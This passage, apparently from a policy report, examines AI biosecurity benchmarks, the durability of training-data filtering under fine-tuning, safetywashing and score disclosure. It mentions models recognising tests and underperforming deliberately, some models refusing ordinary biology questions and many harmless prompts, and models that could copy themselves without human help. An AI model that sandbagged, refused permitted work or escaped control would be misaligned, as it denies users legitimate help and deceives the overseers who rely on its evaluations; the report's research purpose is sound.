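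6 × 6.86 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

The largest protein model needed between 1.4 × 10¹⁹ and 2.4 × 10¹⁹. Either attack costs less than $100, so computing cost alone does not explain why filtering seems more durable in language models.

Access to data explains more. Most of the relevant protein sequences are already in public databases, in a standard format and labelled by virus. Hazardous prose is scattered through a much larger literature, and someone has to recognise it. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of collecting data out of their estimate because it is small for protein models, but they warn that it may not be small elsewhere.

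Closely related viruses also have similar sequences, which helps an attacker because a model that trains on one learns something about the others. A fact about one laboratory method is less likely to reveal the details of another. The tests probably matter too. One of them measured how well a model predicts sequences, and further training on sequences gives it direct practice at that task, whereas a language model that trains on papers still has to turn what it has read into answers.

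If this explanation is right, filtering offers the most lasting protection when the hazardous knowledge consists of specific facts in text that is hard to collect, and much less when the missing data is easy to download.

### Which developers filter, and why

Several open-weight developers filter their training data, but most say little about it. Maiwald and colleagues give Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 as examples, and OpenAI's gpt-oss is another. O'Brien and colleagues looked at public statements by AI companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and found that none gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much, by what method or how it had checked the result.

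Moonshot has since published its comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with an unfiltered version. Developers of biological models have published evidence too. ESM3-open's developers showed that their model was much worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins but nearly as good on other proteins. Evo 2's developers reported that it did poorly on the viruses they had left out. These results describe the models at release, before anyone had tried to restore the missing knowledge.

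Developers already get some benefit from filtering. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights. But a developer can make that argument without showing that the effects of filtering would survive further training.

None of these accounts gives a shared benchmark score or outside pressure as the reason for filtering. Moonshot cited an aim of its own, and the makers of Evo 2 were responding to general concerns about biosecurity. Published scores may have influenced some of these decisions privately, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

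WMDP has clearly helped safety research on filtering in another way. O'Brien and colleagues used its papers to build their filter and to attack the filtered models, and they used its questions to measure the results. However, this does not show that public scores change what companies do.

Developers may also have a commercial reason not to filter. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a researcher's frustration with closed models that refuse ordinary biology questions. In September, a colleague graded several models' reports on a method for preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused the task. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85% at their highest effort settings, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 75%, and DeepSeek's report cost five cents. One question graded by one person is weak evidence of which model is best, but it shows why a developer might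 see biology knowledge as a selling point. A precise filter could leave most of that knowledge intact, while a crude one that removed every paper with two suspicious terms might drive away legitimate users.

### Which score would reward lasting removal

Suppose three developers start with the same plans for a model. One removes nothing, one makes the model unlearn the hazardous biology after training, and one filters that material out of the data before training. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern O'Brien and colleagues found, assuming that the effect of unlearning fades as that of circuit breaking did.

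| Method | Score at release | After harmless training | After training on the hazardous subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 45% | 45% | 47% |
| Unlearning | 26% | 42% | 46% |
| Filtering | 27% | 27% | 36% |

If developers report only the score at release, unlearning looks marginally better than filtering. It is also more convenient, since developers can apply it to a finished model. A shared test with one score would therefore encourage developers to use the less durable method.

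A second score, measured after further training, would correct this. The harmless training in the middle column is the easiest to standardise, because evaluators need no sensitive text and can publish the whole procedure. It would expose the most superficial methods, and ordinary users would also learn whether adapting the model might weaken its protection. But an attacker would train on relevant material, so a developer that wants to claim its model is safe to release should also report the result in the last column.

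Developers should report the score itself rather than the increase. In the example, the model from which nothing was removed gains only two points from training on the hazardous subject, while the filtered model gains nine. Ranking models by increase would reward the developer that removed nothing, because its model had little left to learn.

The questions should also be new to the developer. O'Brien's filter and the WMDP questions rely on many of the same papers. A company could remove only WMDP's sources and get an excellent score while leaving similar knowledge elsewhere in the training data. An outside evaluator could prevent this with private questions on the same subjects. The evaluator should also measure general ability after the extra training, so that a model does not look safe merely because the training has damaged it.

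Large developers could afford this test. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as O'Brien's models. If the $50 estimate scales with model size, a single run on the same amount of text would cost around $20,000, not counting staff time or the difficulty of training so large a model. Outsiders with enough equipment could run the same test after release, so a developer that declined to publish the second score could not keep it hidden for long.

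A second score would give less credit to the filters on protein models, since their effect largely disappears after less than $80 of training. That would be fair, and it might encourage developers to use other protections. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the most sensitive data. They also describe an experimental method that concentrates hazardous knowledge in a small part of a model during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users. A test after further training would show whether this method's effect lasts longer than that of filtering.

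Whoever runs the shared test would have to announce the second score before developers choose their training data, which happens months before they have a model to test. By the time they see a bad result, unlearning may be the only option they can still afford.

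## Whether publishing scores helps or harms safety

A second score, taken after further training, will encourage developers to filter their data only if they care about that score. They might care because customers, officials or journalists treat developers differently based on the scores. Developers might also respond in unwanted ways, such as by advertising a high score. Anyone arguing for or against publication therefore has to explain who reads the scores, what those readers do, and why that would change developers' behaviour.

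### Pressure from customers, governments and the press

Supporters of publication expect outsiders to compare developers and press the careless ones to improve. Outsiders can already make some comparisons when a test's questions are public. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) used WMDP's chemistry questions to compare four closed models from 2024 without their developers' help. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70% to 75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. On a separate set of dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half, while the other three complied with 10% to 15%. Neither score alone would have shown that GPT-4o could answer most of the chemistry questions and also often complied with dangerous requests.

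Buyers may not act on a comparison of models' scores. Diners avoid a dirty restaurant to protect themselves, but a company that uses a model to answer customers' emails gains nothing if the model knows less virology, because the people at risk are strangers. Some buyers may worry about their reputation, but most will probably choose on price and quality.

Governments have more reason to care about safety, and they could pay for it directly. Hedlin proposes that the US government commit tens of billions of dollars in advance to American open-weight models that meet set criteria for performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. A score on a shared benchmark could be one of the criteria. Developers would then have a financial reason to do well on the benchmark, which a public ranking alone may not give them.

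Pressure from the press depends on what journalists can see. A ranking by refusals alone would favour a model that refuses everything, so Marshall and colleagues' public tracker shows both how often each model refuses dangerous prompts and how often it answers harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate on dangerous prompts, at 96.4%, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, while most of the 52 models answered more than 98%.

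The clearest known case of a test changing a developer's behaviour began with a private report. On 30 October 2026, SecureBio told OpenAI about a problem with GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals on DNA screening. OpenAI supplied a corrected version on 6 November and released the model on 17 November. SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, so public reaction cannot have caused the correction, although OpenAI may have acted partly because it expected a public report. The correction concerned refusals, which people who download an open-weight model can often remove.

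### Early warning for defenders

Scores might also help defenders, such as software maintainers and companies that screen DNA orders. If they learn that a closed model has gained a dangerous ability, they can prepare before an open-weight model catches up. In cybersecurity, this would have given them a useful lead of roughly five months in 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, performed about as well on AISI's tests as a closed model from June.

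Defenders need more than a total score. A DNA supplier who reads that a model got 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) still doesn't know which orders to examine more closely. The details that would help the supplier might also help an attacker, which is a reason to share them privately.

IAPS's *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes that developers and independent researchers report worrying AI abilities to a coordinator in the US government, who would pass the important reports to defenders in government agencies and companies. Some of the reporting could be mandatory. This would give defenders the evidence early while keeping it from attackers.

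But those outside the network, including many small software projects and most foreign laboratories, would learn nothing. IAPS also limited its proposal to American companies and law, while most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Publishing a total score and sending the details through the coordinator would reach more people. If a model's weights are already public, the coordinator could not rely on developers to report anything, but government institutes could test the model themselves.

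### Credit for safety or for a weak model

A developer that removes hazardous knowledge from a model might want a public score to prove it. AISI notes that developers have cited data filtering to justify publishing weights, so there is some demand for such proof. But readers can credit the developer only if they can tell a model that had knowledge removed from one that never had much.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied a similar confusion across many safety tests. They combined 12 tests of general ability into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked whether the models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on safety. Scores on about half of the safety tests closely followed general ability. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the correlation was 81.2%, where 100% would mean identical rankings.

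A company can improve its score on such a test just by training a larger model, and present the improvement as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". They think companies do it partly for public relations, especially under pressure from the public or regulators. Warnings from a test's designers don't seem to prevent it. The designers of BBQ, a test of social bias, included some questions only for comparison with the real test, but Google DeepMind reported the results on those questions as a measure of safety.

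More capable models tended to look less safe on WMDP. Ren and colleagues reversed the benchmark's scores so that less hazardous knowledge counted as safer, and found correlations with general ability of −87.5% in biology, −81.1% in chemistry and −86.0% in cybersecurity. Because a developer could not improve its result by building a stronger model, they concluded that such tests are not prone to safetywashing.

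A strong negative correlation with general ability also allows a less common form of safetywashing, in which a developer presents a weak model as a carefully built one. A correlation of −87.5% means that general ability accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in the biology rankings (0.875² = 0.77). A low score may therefore mostly reflect low ability rather than precautions by the developer. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 could be judged worse than GPT-2 because GPT-2 cannot produce some harmful outputs.

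A better measure of effort would compare each model with others of similar general ability. Suppose models that score 60% on a general test usually score about 50% on WMDP biology, and models that score 85% usually score about 80%. A WMDP score of 50% is typical for the weaker models, but a stronger model with that score is 30 points below its peers, so its developer has probably removed or hidden knowledge. Testing the model again after further training would help show which.

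Later research suggests caution about such comparisons. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that three safety tests for AI agents ranked the same 18 models quite differently. In an early sample of seven models, those that did well on one test tended to do badly on another, with a correlation of −0.64, but across all 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A ranking based on a handful of models could easily reward or punish developers for a chance pattern.

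### Training to the test and false reassurance

Public rankings encourage competition, which is useful when the only way to rise is to do the task better. On a test of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP, a developer may be tempted to make its model look safer by suppressing the answers to those particular questions while leaving similar knowledge in place. Training on the answers, the usual way to cheat on a benchmark, would make the model look more dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models also increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them, so a capable model might underperform deliberately.

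We don't know how often developers train to safety tests. *GIM* (2026), a general benchmark with a public half and a private half, offers some reassurance about ordinary contamination. The two halves ranked 47 model configurations almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.97, and no model did suspiciously well on the public half. But developers gain from high scores on a general test, so we can infer little from this result about tests on which they may prefer low scores.

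One way to limit the damage is to publish more about each score. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) proposes a short record of how the testers ran the model and what they did about contamination. Testers could answer "not controlled", because most evaluations do not control for every kind of contamination and readers are better off knowing that. If the test makers can't reveal how they produce new questions, they should name a date after which people should stop comparing scores.

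False reassurance does more harm than an inaccurate ranking. After seeing a low score, an official may drop plans for further testing, or a company may release a model it would otherwise have held back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies and governments already base some highly consequential release decisions partly on such evaluations. The risk is greatest with superficial unlearning, which lowers the score without removing the knowledge.

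A published score can make weak evidence look more precise than it is and give readers false reassurance. That risk is a good reason to publish the methods with the score rather than keep the results private, since secrecy doesn't make the evidence any stronger and leaves fewer people to notice mistakes. Epoch AI could question Anthropic's 125% threshold, and readers could learn why o3 and o1 had tied on the VCT, because the companies had published the details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* adds that companies sometimes test under severe time pressure before a release, which makes a wider group of reviewers more valuable.

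### High scores as advertisements and as guides for misuse

Scientists want much of the knowledge that counts as a warning sign on these tests. In the September 2026 comparison on bede.im, for example, two open models answered a laboratory question best and Claude Opus 5.5 refused it. Bede Constantinides, who runs the site, and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick chose the question partly because scientists had published little about it and the answer was counterintuitive. The VCT tests similarly rare knowledge.

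The open models' lead depended on running them at a higher effort setting. When every model ran at "high" effort, Kimi K3 tied with Claude Opus 5 at 75% and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell to 60%. The whole comparison cost $4.59. Its conclusion, that researchers need a backup model if Anthropic's filter flags their field as risky, doesn't depend on the exact ranking.

A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and a low refusal rate make a model more attractive to virologists, so publishing these results could reward developers for the knowledge that publication was meant to discourage. The effect is probably small for general-purpose models, since few of their customers work in virology, but it could be large for a developer that sells mainly to scientists.

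Attackers can also read the rankings. Marshall and colleagues warn of "model shopping", in which someone looks for a model that will answer a dangerous question, and their tracker shows where to start. Still, anyone could find a permissive model by trying a few for an afternoon, so the tracker saves an attacker little effort. It may help regulators and hosting companies more, because they need evidence about many models at once.

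Marshall and colleagues withheld the name of one topic and used a code name instead. The topic accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest Claude models wrongly answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt about it. Withholding the name seems a good choice, because attackers could have used it to find questions that even the most cautious models would answer.

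Publicity may also do harm less directly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has worried that drawing attention to AI-assisted bioterrorism could lead more people to attempt it, especially after the first well-publicised incident. He still thought public discussion was worthwhile, though not obviously so. A headline about a free chatbot that can help make a bioweapon might inspire an attempt, though a virology test score of 61% is unlikely to do so by itself.

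### Costs for developers who take part

A small developer can run WMDP cheaply, but expert testing and hostile training cost much more. If only conscientious developers pay for them, competitors who skip this work save time and money. Under a relative threshold, those competitors' releases can also raise the level of danger permitted for everyone else.

Stricter safeguards may also add little safety, because an attacker can switch to a permissive model such as DeepSeek-V3.1. A small company might reasonably ask why it should pay for them.

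Open-weight developers can't avoid being compared, because an outside body could test every major release and publish the scores without the developer's cooperation. Using cheap tests to decide which models need expensive ones would also spare most small developers the expensive tests. Outside testing would not force a permissive developer to change, but that developer could no longer escape criticism by publishing nothing.

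### What disclosure rules did in other industries

Nobody has measured the effect of publishing dangerous-knowledge scores, so the best evidence comes from industries with older disclosure rules. American mining is the most encouraging case. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required public companies that own mines to include injuries and safety citations in their annual and quarterly financial reports. A citation is an inspector's formal notice that a mine has broken a safety rule.

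The safety records were already public elsewhere, so the law mainly changed who was likely to see them. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines whose owners had to follow the law with other mines. Citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the covered mines. Labour productivity fell too, which suggests that the companies gave up some output for safety.

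Investors' reactions are a plausible reason. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, which examines the same rule, found that companies lost an average of 0.39% of their market value when they disclosed an order about an imminent danger at a mine. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $39 million, probably enough to concern its managers.

Restaurant hygiene grades are a more famous case with much weaker evidence. Los Angeles introduced them in 1998, and a 2003 study by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that this result did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced,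 so illness there was likely to fall anyway. The same apparent effect also appeared in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They accepted that the fall in Los Angeles was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but a fall that also occurred where the rules had not changed is poor evidence that the rules caused it. Ho and colleagues add that better study designs could miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions. It is therefore still uncertain whether the grades reduced illness.

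There is better evidence that diners notice hygiene scores when choosing a restaurant. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that after San Francisco's scores appeared on the review site Yelp, intended purchases at low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% compared with those at higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning reduced intended purchases by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to get a second warning.

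Other studies have found problems with restaurant grading schemes. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that when Maricopa County in Arizona made grades voluntary, only 58% of inspections led to a grade posted online. *Fudging the Nudge* examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found problems with the grading itself, including grade inflation in San Diego. AI developers who choose their own tests and grade their own models have even more room to be lenient.

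AI differs from both industries in ways that mostly weaken the case for disclosure:

- Mines have enough injuries for researchers to count them and see whether a rule works. Nobody can yet check benchmark scores against a record of AI-assisted attacks.
- Investors punished mining companies under American securities law. A similar rule would reach a Chinese open-weight developer only if it listed its shares in the United States.
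- A mine can correct a hazard after a bad report. An open-weight developer can improve its next model but can't correct the copies that people already have.
- A safer mine or a cleaner restaurant is usually better for the people who use it, while a model with less biology may be worse for biologists.

The mining and Yelp results suggest that where a score appears matters, even when the information is already public. A dashboard on an evaluator's website will reach specialists. A rating on the model's download page would reach far more of its users, but a raw VCT score there might advertise the model. Showing whether the model passed a test of lasting safeguards would be safer.

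### Publishing scores without publishing questions

A test maker can publish all the scores and keep the questions secret, or do the reverse. Public questions let outsiders find mistakes, such as the cues to the correct answer in WMDP's answer options, and let small developers and academics run the test without permission. But they also let developers make a model suppress the answers to those particular questions, and attackers can read them too.

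The best tests of real danger are often the least suitable for publication, because they could also be the most useful to an attacker. *ABC-Bench* recommends that a set of tasks cover the successive steps of a route to harm, so that testers can estimate whether a model would succeed at the whole route. An attacker could use the same list to plan, which is why Ackerman and colleagues restrict theirs.

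There are several options between full publication and full secrecy. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) lists public questions without answers, access for researchers only, and tests whose tasks change continually. *Hashmarks* (2023) proposes publishing each answer only as a hash, a code that is easy to compute from the answer but hard to reverse. A tester can hash a model's answer and check whether the two hashes match. This does not work for multiple-choice questions, because anyone can hash every option and see which one matches. *Hashmarks* describes its method as an imperfect balance between checking knowledge and spreading it.

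Mixed designs, which publish some material and restrict the rest, are more practical. AILuminate, a general safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, divides more than 24,000 prompts per language into a public practice set and a private official set. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives the overall results of a related test of attempts to get round safeguards, but reserves the detailed evidence for approved auditors and researchers.

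| Design | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public questions and answers | WMDP | Anyone can run and check the test | Developers can train on the questions or suppress the answers |
| Restricted questions | VCT | Questions stay useful for longer and reveal less | Outsiders have to trust the test's owner |
| Public practice set and private official set | AILuminate | A gap between the two scores can reveal training to the test | Somebody has to write, guard and replace the private set |

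For tests of dangerous knowledge, a mixed design with public and private question sets looks best. But if the public set contains only mild questions and the private set contains the sensitive ones, a difference in scores between the sets may reflect difficulty or subject matter rather than cheating. The test makers should write both sets to the same standard and divide the questions between them at random. They could keep the most sensitive questions in a third set for government testers, and publish only whether the results from that set changed the overall conclusion.

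Secrecy can also be partial. STREAM asks for one example question, which is of almost no use for training or for an attack but shows readers whether the test requires factual knowledge or difficult judgement.

### Whether to withhold the most capable open models

Scores can inform a release decision only if someone is willing to withhold a model, and people who worry about the risks disagree about when to do so. In 2025, Greenblatt estimated that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. Most of these deaths would come from an increase of somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points in the annual chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he thought had killed about 30 million people. An extra 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths comes to 30,000 a year, so reaching his total requires a larger increase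 or some deadlier outbreaks. He called the estimate very uncertain.

Greenblatt nevertheless advised people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against such releases. He thought open weights would reduce the greater danger of humans losing control of advanced AI, because they help outside researchers study safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He did not recommend campaigning for them either, and he wanted developers to test properly for biological risk and filter virology out of the training data.

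He took a different view of more capable models. He thought it would probably be bad to publish the weights of a model that could make AI research progress about 1.5 times as fast, or one that could copy itself and keep running without human help. He also expected the case against publication to become much stronger once models could significantly speed up the development of new biological weapons.

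One objection to his position is that safety researchers mostly use small open models, because large ones are expensive and awkward to run. If so, developers could withhold their largest models and still provide most of the research benefit. The objection would be weaker if better tools made large models easier to study.

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the ability to switch the model off, because no company or government can disable copies that people have already downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic used that ability. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both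 models off for customers worldwide.

Supporters of openness can draw the opposite lesson from the same episode, since one government's decision took away a tool that thousands of customers relied on, though they had broken no rule. People who run their own copy of an open model do not face that risk. Scientists whose ordinary questions trigger a company's filters have a similar reason to want their own copy.

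Hedlin thinks an American ban would only give the market to China. He also thinks the two countries could agree on common rules more easily if both had leading open-weight models, because each would be giving up something comparable. The United States could then share new safeguards with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. His argument is stronger against a ban in one country than against an agreement that covers both.

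Hedlin's and Greenblatt's proposals both need tests that outsiders trust. Hedlin's government buyers would have to decide which models are safe enough to pay for, and someone would have to notice when a model had crossed Greenblatt's thresholds. WMDP and the VCT could help the buyers decide, but they would be of little use for Greenblatt's thresholds because neither measures whether a model can speed up AI research, keep itself running or invent a new weapon.
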